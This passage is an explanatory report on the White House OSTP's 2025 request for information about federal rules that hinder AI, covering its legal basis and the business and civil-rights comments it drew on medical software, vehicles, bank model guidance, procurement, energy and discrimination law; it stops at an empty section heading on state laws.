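# The White House's 2025 request for information on federal rules that hinder AI

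## July to September 2025: where the request came from and what it asked

On 26 September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the American public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder the development, deployment and adoption of artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone could respond by the 27 October deadline, including companies, trade groups, universities and tribal governments. The AI Action Plan, a strategy the Trump administration published on 23 July, had recommended the request. OSTP made it because it believed that most federal regulation predates modern AI and assumes that a human does the work.

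OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes up three pages of the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal (90 FR 46422). Comments went to docket OSTP-TECH-2025-0067 on Regulations.gov. The notice is a request for information (RFI), a published call for public comment that gathers evidence but does not itself change any rule. Any change would have to come later, mostly from outside OSTP.

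### Who can change a federal rule

Congress set up OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the White House's earlier science advisory structure. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) lists the director's statutory duties, which include advising the president on science and technology, helping with the research budget and helping to coordinate federal research programmes. The office is small, and Congress gave it $7.96 million for fiscal year 2023. Its director also chairs the National Science and Technology Council, which, according to the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page, coordinates science and technology policymaking across the executive branch.

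OSTP advises the president and leads discussions among agencies, but it cannot repeal another agency's rule. If it concludes that a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation is holding back a useful product, it can tell the president and press the FDA to act, but the FDA has to repeal the regulation itself.

How hard an obstacle is to remove depends on its legal form. A statute is a law passed by Congress, and only Congress can amend or repeal it. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under power delegated by Congress. The National Archives' *Office of the Federal Register (OFR)* page distinguishes them by where they are published, with statutes in the U.S. Code (U.S.C.) and regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR).

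An agency can change its own regulations, but the Administrative Procedure Act requires the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments (typically for at least 30 days), review them, and publish a final rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments. The White House budget office reviews significant rules before publication. Opponents can then sue, and courts generally give a repeal the same scrutiny as a new rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*.

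Guidance, an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads or applies the rules, is easier to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that an agency can do so without notice and comment unless a specific statute requires otherwise. But the next administration can withdraw the replacement just as quickly.

An RFI comes before all of these procedures. According to *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, agencies generally use RFIs when deciding whether to act at all and what general approach to take. An agency that issues a final regulation has to answer the comments on its proposal, but OSTP announced that it would not respond to individual submissions and that a submission created no binding commitment to pursue the ideas discussed. If a submission persuaded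 an agency to change a regulation, the agency would normally still have to publish a proposal and invite comments again.

### From Executive Order 14179 to the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on the safe development and use of AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to produce an action plan for American "global AI dominance".

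The order also required the same advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. This review was much narrower than the September request because it covered only actions taken under one revoked order. It left out decades of older law on matters such as medical devices and vehicle safety. The order gave the White House no new power over regulators, and a standard clause preserved the authority that the law grants to each agency.

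A first public consultation followed in February. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the foundation published on OSTP's behalf, asked what the plan should contain. Respondents could write up to 15 pages on any AI topic by 15 March. The request suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centres, export controls, and "regulation and governance". NITRD, the federal computing-research programme whose coordination office ran the exercise, posted 10,068 responses. The White House announced their publication in April and described comments on topics from chip manufacturing to workforce training. This consultation sought advice on a whole strategy, whereas the September request asked respondents to identify specific rules that hinder AI, down to the section number.

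The Action Plan came out on 23 July, 181 days after the order. Its first recommended action, under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", is for OSTP to ask businesses and the public about "current Federal regulations that hinder AI innovation and adoption" and then "work with relevant Federal agencies to take appropriate action" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies). OSTP's notice misquotes this slightly, as "innovation or adoption". The Plan's wording covers regulations, but OSTP also asked about statutes, guidance, forms and administrative processes, and so invited complaints that the executive branch could not settle alone.

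The second recommended action is the stronger of the two. It calls for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to work with all federal agencies to "identify, revise, or repeal" rules of nearly every kind that unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment. OMB does not have to ask the public first. Its work should be consistent with Executive Order 14192, a general deregulation order of 31 January 2025 that does not mention AI.

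That order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), requires an agency to name at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one, unless the law forbids it. For fiscal year 2025, the total added cost of new regulations, after counting the savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". The order counts guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements as regulations but exempts rules on military, national security, immigration and some other functions. The OMB director enforces the order and generally must approve a rule before an agency can put it on the government's published regulatory agenda, while OSTP has no comparable power.

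This makes cause and effect hard to establish. By September 2025, every agency under the order had been looking for rules to cut for almost eight months, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. An agency that needed ten repeals could easily choose a rule that a company had also named in its comment to OSTP, even if the comment had no influence. The Action Plan also includes other measures that could produce similar results, such as a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders for any that unduly burden AI. An agency's own explanation would be better evidence. ACUS recommends that agencies proposing a rule after an RFI say how the comments influenced the proposal, but the law doesn't require it.

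### What Kratsios said beforehand

Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, had been chief technology officer in the first Trump administration and had then worked for Scale AI, a data-labelling company. On 10 September he testified about the Action Plan before a Senate subcommittee. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz takes up Kratsios's point that the executive branch "can only go so far" as he announces the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let firms apply for temporary waivers.

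Two days later, in an interview with the news site Axios, Kratsios said that OSTP would put the question to the public later that month (Gold and Curi, 2025, *AI+ Government*). He contrasted the European Union's single comprehensive AI law with the American approach, which he called "use-case and sector-specific". His examples were health care, where regulations could hold back particular medical devices, and finance, where he mentioned rules on algorithmic trading and consumer protection. He also supported regulatory sandboxes, which let a firm test a product under supervision with some rules waived for a limited time. But he saw some of the clearest cases for limits in children's use of AI, and he welcomed a new Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots.

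### Assumptions, categories and questions

OSTP began by conceding that realising the benefits of AI "cannot be done through complete de-regulation". It said those benefits require policy frameworks that protect the public interest, because public trust leads to wider and faster adoption. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that OSTP wanted to streamline and modernise regulation rather than eliminate it. *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules that Hinder AI Development* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the request as the first concrete action aimed at reducing AI regulation. The text supports both readings. OSTP said it was especially interested in rules that serve important purposes but fit AI badly, and it asked for changes that preserve those purposes. But it did not ask where protection is too weak, or which existing rules help adoption by giving people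 a reason to trust the technology. Some respondents rejected that framing, including EPIC in *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*.

In OSTP's account, older rules rest on five assumptions about human-operated systems:

- People make, document and explain decisions in such a way that others can trace the reasoning to a human being.
- Legal responsibility falls on human actors, or on clearly identifiable decision points inside an organisation.
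- Humans review, supervise or can step into the process, because the rules prescribe it.
- Data rules on collection, retention, sharing and permitted use need not allow for the scale at which AI developers train on data and reuse it.
- Testing and certification deal with a static product, or with a service that a person delivers, and not with a system that goes on learning.

OSTP said the list was incomplete. It then sorted the resulting barriers into five categories and suggested remedies for three of them. The first two of its six questions apply to every category. In question (i), OSTP asks which AI activities federal rules are inhibiting or delaying, what the specific barrier is, and what removing it would make possible. In question (ii), it asks for the particular statutes, regulations or policies in the respondent's sector, with a citation to the CFR or the U.S. Code where there is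 one. The other four questions are narrower, and each corresponds to one of the categories.

| Category | What OSTP meant by it | Remedy OSTP suggested | Matching question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A rule assumes human operators, but flexible application could often still meet its aim | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional approvals, time-limited experimental authority | (iii) Which administrative tools already exist but go underused, and where in the law are they? |
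| Structural incompatibility | A legal framework cannot accommodate an AI use, for instance because a statute requires a human decision-maker | New legislation or a comprehensive revision of the regulations | (iv) What changes would make deployment lawful and keep the rule's objectives? |
| Lack of regulatory clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but nobody can be sure how to comply | Authoritative guidance, interpretive rules, sector-specific standards, clear enforcement priorities | (v) Which form of clarification would work best? |
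| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself | None stated | None of its own |
| Organisational factors | Gaps in skills, capacity or acceptance affect how agencies use the powers they have | None stated | (vi) Do such barriers exist, and how might federal action address them? |

The pairing is easy to infer from the wording. Questions (iv), (v) and (vi) repeat the language of their categories almost exactly. Question (iii) does not contain the word "mismatch", but it mentions the same tools OSTP had just proposed for mismatches.

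OSTP therefore asked no question specifically about direct hindrance, although it called such rules "a major hindrance". Respondents could still name such a rule under (i) or (ii). OSTP didn't explain the gap. It may have thought the remedy for a rule aimed at AI, withdrawing it, was too obvious to ask about. It may also have expected few such rules to remain after the review under Executive Order 14179. Its only example was guidance that stops federal employees from using AI on their work computers for reasonable purposes, which the government can fix without hearing from industry.

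### One product, five diagnoses

Each category points to a different remedy, and the remedy determines who has to act. In its health care example, OSTP wrote that regulators built the rules for medical devices around human clinicians and discrete updates, and that it may be hard to apply them to a diagnostic tool that updates continuously. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in medical scans. The FDA has approved one version, but the company wants to keep retraining the software on new scans, and it tells OSTP that federal rules are in its way.

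If the obstacle is a mismatch, the rule calls for a new review of each significant change in order to keep unsafe devices away from patients. The FDA might serve that purpose in another way, such as a conditional approval that permits updates within agreed limits as long as the company tests each one. The FDA could do this alone, without changing the rule, provided that it already has the power to grant the exception. This is why the White House asks for a citation to that power in question (iii).

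If the statute itself requires a new approval for every altered version, with no exceptions, the problem is structural incompatibility and a waiver will not help. Congress would have to amend the law, and the company's most useful answer to question (iv) would be a proposed amendment that still protects patients. If the requirement is instead in an FDA regulation and the statute allows alternatives, the FDA could rewrite the regulation through notice and comment, which is slower than a waiver but does not need a vote in Congress.

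The law might also already permit some updates without making clear which ones turn the software into a new device. A cautious company would then avoid even permitted updates. The FDA could clarify the distinction in guidance, which it could normally issue without notice and comment. However, the guidance would not be legally binding, and the FDA could later withdraw it.

A rule that barred only AI devices from changing after approval would be a direct hindrance. Removing it would take new guidance, a rulemaking or an act of Congress, depending on where the ban was written. If the FDA already had the flexibility to allow such changes, but its reviewers did not know of it or were too few to use it, the barrier would be organisational. The company would then be helped by more or better-trained FDA staff rather than by a rule change.

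A company may not know which of these descriptions fits its case, and it has reasons to prefer some over others. A waiver or guidance document can come sooner, but a statute is harder for the next administration to undo. Two firms with the same complaint about the same software could therefore ask OSTP for different things, one for clearer guidance and the other for legislation.

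## October 2025: the federal rules that businesses named as barriers

The Federal Register page for the request showed 793 comments in June 2026. The docket had only 243 shortly before the deadline, so most comments arrived or went online after that. The February consultation drew more than twelve times as many responses, perhaps because more people have ideas about AI strategy than have complaints about a specific regulation.

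The commenters chose to write, and a company that finds a rule costly has more reason to do so than one that has adapted to it. The letters discussed below are a small selection, and the seven most important come from four business associations, OpenAI and two policy organisations that favour lighter regulation. The letters are good evidence of what organised business wanted, but not of how common a complaint was across the docket, and few document the alleged delays or costs.

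### Medical software and health data

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate or treat a disease. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some functions, including many administrative ones. TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the exemption is not absolute, because the FDA can still step in where it has safety concerns. It asked for guidance stating that only AI that directly informs diagnosis and treatment counts as a device, which would clearly exclude hospital workflow software.

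In its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly asked for a quicker way to establish that a product falls outside the FDA's authority and for guidance with up-to-date examples. Neither association named a product that the FDA had wrongly treated as a device.

The other difficulty, as in the tumour-scan example, is that each significant update may need a new review. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, attributed this to the premarket approval rules in 21 CFR Part 814, which suit products with one fixed design, such as pacemakers and artificial joints.

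The FDA already has a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how it will monitor the results. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025, so the commenters mostly wanted to expand their use. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, criticised the FDA in its *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* for refusing such plans in certain types of premarket submission, which it did not specify. It considered the refusals inconsistent with the agency's statutory authority.

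Fruits and colleagues went further, suggesting that the FDA approve a manufacturer's system for testing, validating and monitoring updates, and then let the product improve within set limits. They also asked Congress to amend 21 U.S.C. § 360c to allow provisional approval of AI devices based on promising but limited clinical data, with required follow-up studies. Patients would get new tools sooner, but some safety evidence would arrive only after doctors had begun using them.

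The Chamber also named 21 CFR Part 11, which sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Companies must, for example, validate their systems, restrict access and keep time-stamped audit trails. The Chamber argued that these rules from the late 1990s don't suit modern data technology, and that inconsistent enforcement leaves companies unsure what the FDA expects. It wanted the agency to repeal the outdated provisions and revise the rest. But it didn't identify those provisions or explain which AI product they hinder, although OSTP had asked for both.

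TechNet wrote that the documentation requirements in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are often based on the assumption that a particular clinician opens a record at a particular time. In federated learning, an algorithm trains on records at several hospitals without the records leaving any of them, and it is unclear how a hospital should log that access. TechNet asked the health department to resolve this through guidance or a new rule. The Chamber and Business Roundtable asked more generally for changes that would let companies use health data to develop AI while protecting patients' privacy.

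Payment rules can also be a barrier. Medicare's telehealth rule, 42 CFR § 410.78, requires live audio and video contact between a patient and a practitioner. Fruits and colleagues pointed out that software that analyses data from a wearable sensor around the clock involves no such appointment to bill for. The rule does not prohibit the software, but a hospital has little reason to buy it if it cannot bill for its use. Fruits and colleagues proposed a separate Medicare benefit and new billing codes. AdvaMed (2025), which represents device makers, also sought changes to Medicare payment.

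### Driverless vehicles and pilotless aircraft

Federal vehicle safety standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. Standard 135 (49 CFR § 571.135) requires a foot control for the brakes, and Standard 114 requires theft protection that includes a key-locking system. The Chamber and TechNet both asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to stop requiring manual controls in vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. Both credited the agency with starting this work.

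A manufacturer can already apply for a temporary exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30113 if its vehicle is at least as safe as the standard demands. Fruits and colleagues cited the best-documented delay in any of the seven letters to show how poorly this works. General Motors petitioned in January 2018 for an exemption for a self-driving car based on the Chevrolet Bolt. NHTSA took 15 months to ask for public comment and still had not decided when the company withdrew the petition in 2020.

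As a long-term solution, they proposed performance standards that would require proof that a vehicle can keep its lane, avoid obstacles and obey traffic signals. TechNet suggested requiring a safety record statistically equal to or better than that of human drivers. A new design has no such record when its maker first seeks permission, so NHTSA would also have to decide what evidence to accept before large-scale use.

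Trucks face further rules from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. When a truck stops on a highway, someone must put out warning devices in three places within ten minutes, which is impossible if nobody is on board. The self-driving companies Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. According to TechNet, the agency had recently granted a temporary waiver, and the association wanted a permanent rule. It also objected to the limits on driving hours in 49 CFR Part 395, which make no sense for a machine because they exist to prevent fatigue.

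In aviation, Fruits and colleagues cited 14 CFR Part 61, which requires pilots to hold pilot and medical certificates. They called such requirements sensible for people but absurd for software. They presented this as a regulatory mismatch, but by their own account the main obstacle is in the statute, because 49 U.S.C. § 44703 provides for certifying individuals, which autonomous systems are not. In OSTP's terms, that is structural incompatibility. They therefore proposed that Congress pass a law defining an "operator in command" to include autonomous systems and directing the Federal Aviation Administration to write performance standards for them.

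### Bank models and SR 11-7

Banks use quantitative models to decide whom to lend to, detect fraud and calculate how much capital they need. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covers any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates.

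Under SR 11-7, a bank that wants to use machine learning to spot fraudulent payments should have the model's developers state its purpose, justify the design, assess the data and test where the model fails. Staff who did not build the model and have no stake in the outcome should then validate it by examining whether the design is sound, monitoring its use and comparing its predictions with what happened. The bank should review each model at least once a year, keep an inventory of its models and document them well enough for an outsider to understand how they work. The same expectations apply to models bought from a vendor.

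The Chamber complained that this guidance, SR 11-7, "acts as de facto regulation for banks". Bank examiners assess whether banks follow it, and the Chamber linked it to 12 U.S.C. §§ 1818 and 1831p-1, which let regulators act against unsafe practices and set safety standards. A bank could therefore have good reason to treat the guidance as compulsory.

The Chamber also claimed that the guidance treats all models uniformly, which is harder to accept. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to consider a bank's size, complexity and reliance on models, and it asked for more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The FDIC's version of the guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, generally excludes banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models is significant, complex or risky. Still, the annual review applies to every model, and examiners may have been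 less flexible than the text allows, though the Chamber gave no examples of this. It asked for safe harbours or exemptions for lower-risk models.

Business Roundtable wanted the Federal Reserve to state that SR 11-7 does not apply to generative AI, which produces text and other content, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. It could argue that a model's output must be quantitative under the guidance, and a summary of a phone call is not. But under a footnote, banks should also subject more qualitative methods to "a rigorous control process", so a bank could not easily tell how much checking a chatbot needed.

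Bank lobbies made related requests. The Bank Policy Institute warned OSTP that outdated supervision was delaying tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The American Bankers Association stressed that banks already face an extensive compliance regime, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

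The Chamber also complained about privacy rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which restrict how banks share customers' information. If sending data to a cloud provider counts as sharing, a bank may have to let customers opt out before it trains a model there. The Chamber asked regulators to clarify how banks may use anonymised data and to make explicit exceptions for fraud prevention.

The Chamber also asked regulators to let AI make some decisions about suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering. It contradicted itself by writing that current rules require humans to review and file these reports, and then that no rule clearly permits or prohibits full automation. Regulators have to change a rule if the first statement is right, but may only need to issue guidance if the second is.

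### Selling AI to the government

A cloud service generally needs a security authorisation through FedRAMP, a government-wide programme, before a federal agency uses it. The Chamber and TechNet both reported that adding AI to an authorised product often triggers a full recertification. For example, a vendor that adds a writing assistant to its email service might have to put the whole service through the process again. The Chamber proposed a faster approval path with set criteria, and temporary waivers in the meantime.

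FedRAMP was already introducing a new process, 20x, that relies more on automated and continuous checks than on a one-time audit, and a separate track that gives priority to AI products. TechNet praised both and asked the government to expand them, as did OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025).

They were less satisfied with the Defense Department, which requires cloud services that handle its more sensitive unclassified data to be approved at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The Chamber said, without giving a source, that this delays cloud products and AI models by 8 to 12 months. Lehane also described months-long delays, even for projects with little or no security risk. He asked the department to recognise other agencies' security reviews and to grant temporary approvals for low-risk projects.

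The Chamber saw a deeper problem in how agencies authorise the software they buy. Agencies assess a system at one point in time, but an AI model may change often afterwards, a problem that also arises with medical devices. The Chamber asked for continuous monitoring and clear criteria for when a changed model needs a new authorisation.

Fruits and colleagues discussed bans on AI at federal workplaces, which OSTP had given as an example of a direct hindrance. They named the Veterans Affairs and Energy departments and proposed lists of approved tools instead of prohibitions. They cited a January 2024 news report for the bans, published a year before the Trump administration took office. BSA, the software industry association, also asked for procurement reform in its *Comments on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's RFI* (2025).

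The executive branch can settle many of these matters itself because it is the buyer. The companies asking for this sell to the government, so faster approval would bring them revenue whether or not the old checks were excessive.

### Legal protection for safety testers

AI companies test their safeguards by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If they test for child sexual abuse material and the safeguard fails, the tester may have created an image that is a crime to produce or possess. A company that avoids this risk by not testing will learn less about whether its model can be misused.

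The Chamber asked for a narrow exemption for testing that aims to prevent the sexual exploitation of children. It cited 18 U.S.C. §§ 2258A and 2258E, but those sections cover online providers' duty to report child sexual abuse material and the related definitions. The criminal prohibitions are elsewhere in Title 18. Lehane asked the Justice Department to grant "responsible AI companies" immunity if they test under strict containment, using protocols approved by the department's child exploitation section or a reputable body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

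Lehane named export controls as a second obstacle to testing. They can require a licence for sharing sensitive technical information with foreign nationals, even inside the United States. He wanted a general authorisation for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so that companies could use vetted staff without waiting for individual licences. Unlike most of the requests in the letters, both of these were meant to make it easier for companies to do work that protects the public.

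### Data centres and electricity

Lehane devoted the most space to energy. He wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and he asked for an American target of 100 gigawatts a year. His requests included firmer deadlines for connecting power plants to the grid, quicker connection for data centres that can cut their consumption at peak times, and faster permits under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act.

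The Chamber supported a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, which would replace many individual decisions about building in wetlands and waterways. Business Roundtable reported that environmental impact statements for major projects took a median of about 26 months, down from nearly four years in 2018. These figures support its complaint about delay, but they also show that reviews had become much faster before OSTP's request for information.

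These rules hinder AI only because AI needs a great deal of construction and electricity. A warehouse or factory can need the same permits, and none of the rules was written on the assumption of a human operator. The AI Action Plan had already recommended some of the same changes, including one to the water permit.

### Where the letters agree, and how precisely they cite

| Barrier | Named by | Most specific reference |
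|---|---|---|
| Medical software and its updates | Chamber, TechNet, Business Roundtable, Fruits and colleagues | 21 CFR Part 814; 21 U.S.C. § 360c |
| Manual controls in driverless vehicles | Chamber, TechNet, Fruits and colleagues | 49 CFR §§ 571.114 and 571.135 |
| Bank model guidance | Chamber, Business Roundtable | SR 11-7 |
| FedRAMP | Chamber, TechNet, Lehane | Programme name only |
| Defense Department cloud approvals | Chamber, Lehane | Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide |
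| Child-safety testing | Chamber, Lehane | 18 U.S.C. §§ 2258A and 2258E |
| Permits and grid connections | Chamber, TechNet, Business Roundtable, Lehane | Clean Water Act § 404 |

The letters are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Chamber and TechNet both blamed FedRAMP's "procedural rigidity" in nearly matching sentences. TechNet and Lehane both proposed a "presumption of adequacy" for companies that follow the government's voluntary AI risk framework. Shared members or drafts would explain these similarities better than coincidence.

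Fruits and colleagues followed OSTP's request most closely, answering its six questions in order, citing section numbers and proposing specific amendments. The Chamber cited many provisions, though not always the right ones. TechNet usually cited whole parts of the CFR, while Business Roundtable and Lehane mostly named laws, programmes and guidance without citing the CFR or the U.S. Code.

In *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, CCIA, which credits its members Google and Meta with key advances in AI, wrote that it had not identified any specific regulation already in effect that harmed AI development. It worried instead about pending measures, including import controls that could make data centres more expensive. This does not necessarily conflict with the views of the other respondents, who complained mainly about rules on using AI in hospitals, vehicles and banks.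 The difference suggests that in October 2025 existing federal rules were a bigger problem for adopting AI than for building it.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* focused on antitrust. The free-market group argued that the 2023 Merger Guidelines discourage large companies from buying AI start-ups, and that regulators created uncertainty for companies in 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The first complaint was awkward for the administration because its own Federal Trade Commission chairman had decided in February 2025 to keep the merger guidelines.

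Some requests had little to do with AI. The Chamber asked the FDA to let drug makers replace paper prescribing information and medication guides with electronic versions, and to accept electronic patent notices for generic drugs. These would be reasonable savings with or without AI. The Chamber cited the relevant rules down to the subsection, more precisely than almost anything else in its letter.

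## October 2025: what the commenters disagreed about

Businesses accepted OSTP's question and answered with lists of rules. Consumer and civil rights groups thought it was the wrong question. Commenters who welcomed the request still disagreed about discrimination, copyright and how far the federal government should override the states.

### Whether OSTP asked the right question

EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked OSTP to withdraw the request. It objected that OSTP asked only which laws hinder AI, not which protections are missing. EPIC agreed with OSTP that many rules predate AI but concluded that people therefore need more protection. It pointed to software that makes opaque or biased decisions about housing, jobs and public benefits, and to teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots. It also thought deregulation would be unfair to companies that had spent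 money on legal review and safer products, because the government would be excusing competitors that had not.

Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, argued that public distrust, not regulation, holds AI back. It cited a Pew survey in which 62% of American adults lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and 59% doubted that the industry would act responsibly. The survey shows that people are distrustful, but it doesn't show that distrust keeps them from using AI or that new rules would restore their trust. More regulation may not reassure people who doubt the government's ability to regulate.

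Public Citizen also observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir had reached record valuations under existing law. This is a fair reply to the claim that federal rules are stifling AI developers, but most business letters complained about rules on using AI rather than developing it. Public Citizen wanted OSTP to leave every consumer, labour, environmental and civil rights law at full strength and add new standards, including independent audits of high-impact systems and a ban on manipulative AI companions for children.

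EPIC was worried about harms that no existing rule covers. OSTP had asked for reforms that preserve each rule's purpose, but this would not address those harms.

Fruits and colleagues had a better answer, that existing law already covers most of these harms. Statutes on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products apply whatever technology a company uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup over recruiting software that automatically rejected older applicants.

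Fruits and colleagues recommended waiting for evidence where the risks are still uncertain, because a premature rule is hard to undo. Their model was a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing certain safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, while operators had to disclose the risks and get passengers' informed consent. The comparison works less well for much of what worried EPIC. Unlike a space tourist who knowingly accepts the danger, a tenant may not know that a landlord's software rejected the application.

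Existing law also protects people only if agencies enforce it. Fruits and colleagues cited EEOC guidance from 2023 to show that employment law applies to hiring algorithms. The EEOC had withdrawn that guidance, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Comment Letter on RFI Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the government to restore it. The 34 organisations that signed the letter included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and EPIC. They commended OSTP for seeking input, although EPIC also wanted the request withdrawn.

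### Discrimination and the reasons for refusing a loan

Under the legal test of disparate impact, a practice can count as discrimination because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than five years. The rule applies to everyone, but if it excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, the lender has to justify it. Even a justified rule may be unlawful if a different rule would serve the same purpose with less harm.

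The Chamber wanted discrimination claims about AI models to require proof of intent, and proof that the model "actually incorporated protected-class information", such as an applicant's race. It argued that gaps between groups can have innocent causes, and that companies will give up accurate models if they fear being sued over statistics. President Trump had already taken a similar position in April 2025, when he signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability.

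CDT feared that OSTP would class civil rights laws as a "regulatory mismatch", according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025). The joint letter called these laws the legal infrastructure that makes responsible AI possible. It argued that intent is often impossible to find in an opaque model, and that data such as postcodes and education can reproduce old patterns of exclusion. The Chamber's test would probably impose no liability for a model that was given no data on race but effectively inferred it from postcodes.

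The Chamber's worry about innocent disparities is reasonable, but disparate impact law already allows for them. A lender can defend an accurate model if no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Lenders still bear the cost of looking for alternatives and the risk that a court will disagree, but the Chamber estimated neither. The Chamber also quoted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, as saying that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. However, Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so the Chamber's proposal would require legislation there.

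A second dispute concerned explanations for credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that this also applies to decisions made with complex algorithms, so a lender may not use a model for these decisions if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for them.

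A lender's neural network might predict defaults better than its old scoring system, but refuse a woman's application without anyone at the lender knowing why. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The lender could go back to the old system, or use a tool that changes one item of her data at a time and reruns the network. If the network would have approved her with a credit card balance of $2,000 instead of $6,000, the lender can give the balance as a reason. She can then pay it down or point out that the figure is wrong. But this reason is an inference from the network's behaviour, and a different tool might identify her short employment history instead.

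The Chamber proposed an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models under their internal governance while still meeting the law's transparency requirements. It did not say what lenders would tell applicants. Fruits and colleagues suggested letting lenders give imperfect explanations if these met set standards for documentation and testing. In return, the law would specify that the whole model is subject to disparate impact analysis.

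| Approach | What the applicant would get | How a court or regulator would look for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules in October 2025 | Specific and accurate reasons | Evidence of intent or of disparate impact |
| Chamber | Not specified | Evidence of intent, and of protected data in the model |
| Fruits and colleagues | An explanation that meets set standards, even if the model is not fully interpretable | Disparate impact of the model as a whole |
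| Joint civil rights letter | An understandable explanation and a way to seek redress | Disparate impact, plus independent audits before and after launch |

The Chamber would therefore weaken both protections. The woman might learn less about why the lender refused her, and she would have to prove more in court. Fruits and colleagues would relax the first protection but keep the second. They reasoned that explanations do not directly advance the law's goal, which they took to be similar approval rates for similarly qualified applicants. This overlooks the value of a reason to the applicant, since equal approval rates would not correct a mistake in her file. However, she would need the lender's overall figures, not just her refusal letter, to see that it turns down more women than men with the same finances.

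The joint letter asked for independent audits of AI used in housing, lending, employment, public benefits and criminal justice. Companies would have to publish aggregate results for each protected group and fix the problems auditors found. The letter did not estimate what this would cost or specify how small a lender or landlord would have to be to qualify for an exemption.

The alliance also noted in its press release, *Civil Rights Coalition Urges the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025), that the White House budget office's own memo on federal AI, M-25-21, relies on human oversight, explainability and accountability, which OSTP's request treated as possible burdens. The memo makes it harder to dismiss human oversight as a leftover from before AI, although the government can reasonably hold itself to a higher standard than it sets for a private lender.

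Despite their disagreements, the civil rights groups and Fruits and colleagues both wanted regulators to say which tests for bias are adequate. Lenders could then test their models without guessing what examiners would accept.

### State laws in a request about federal ones

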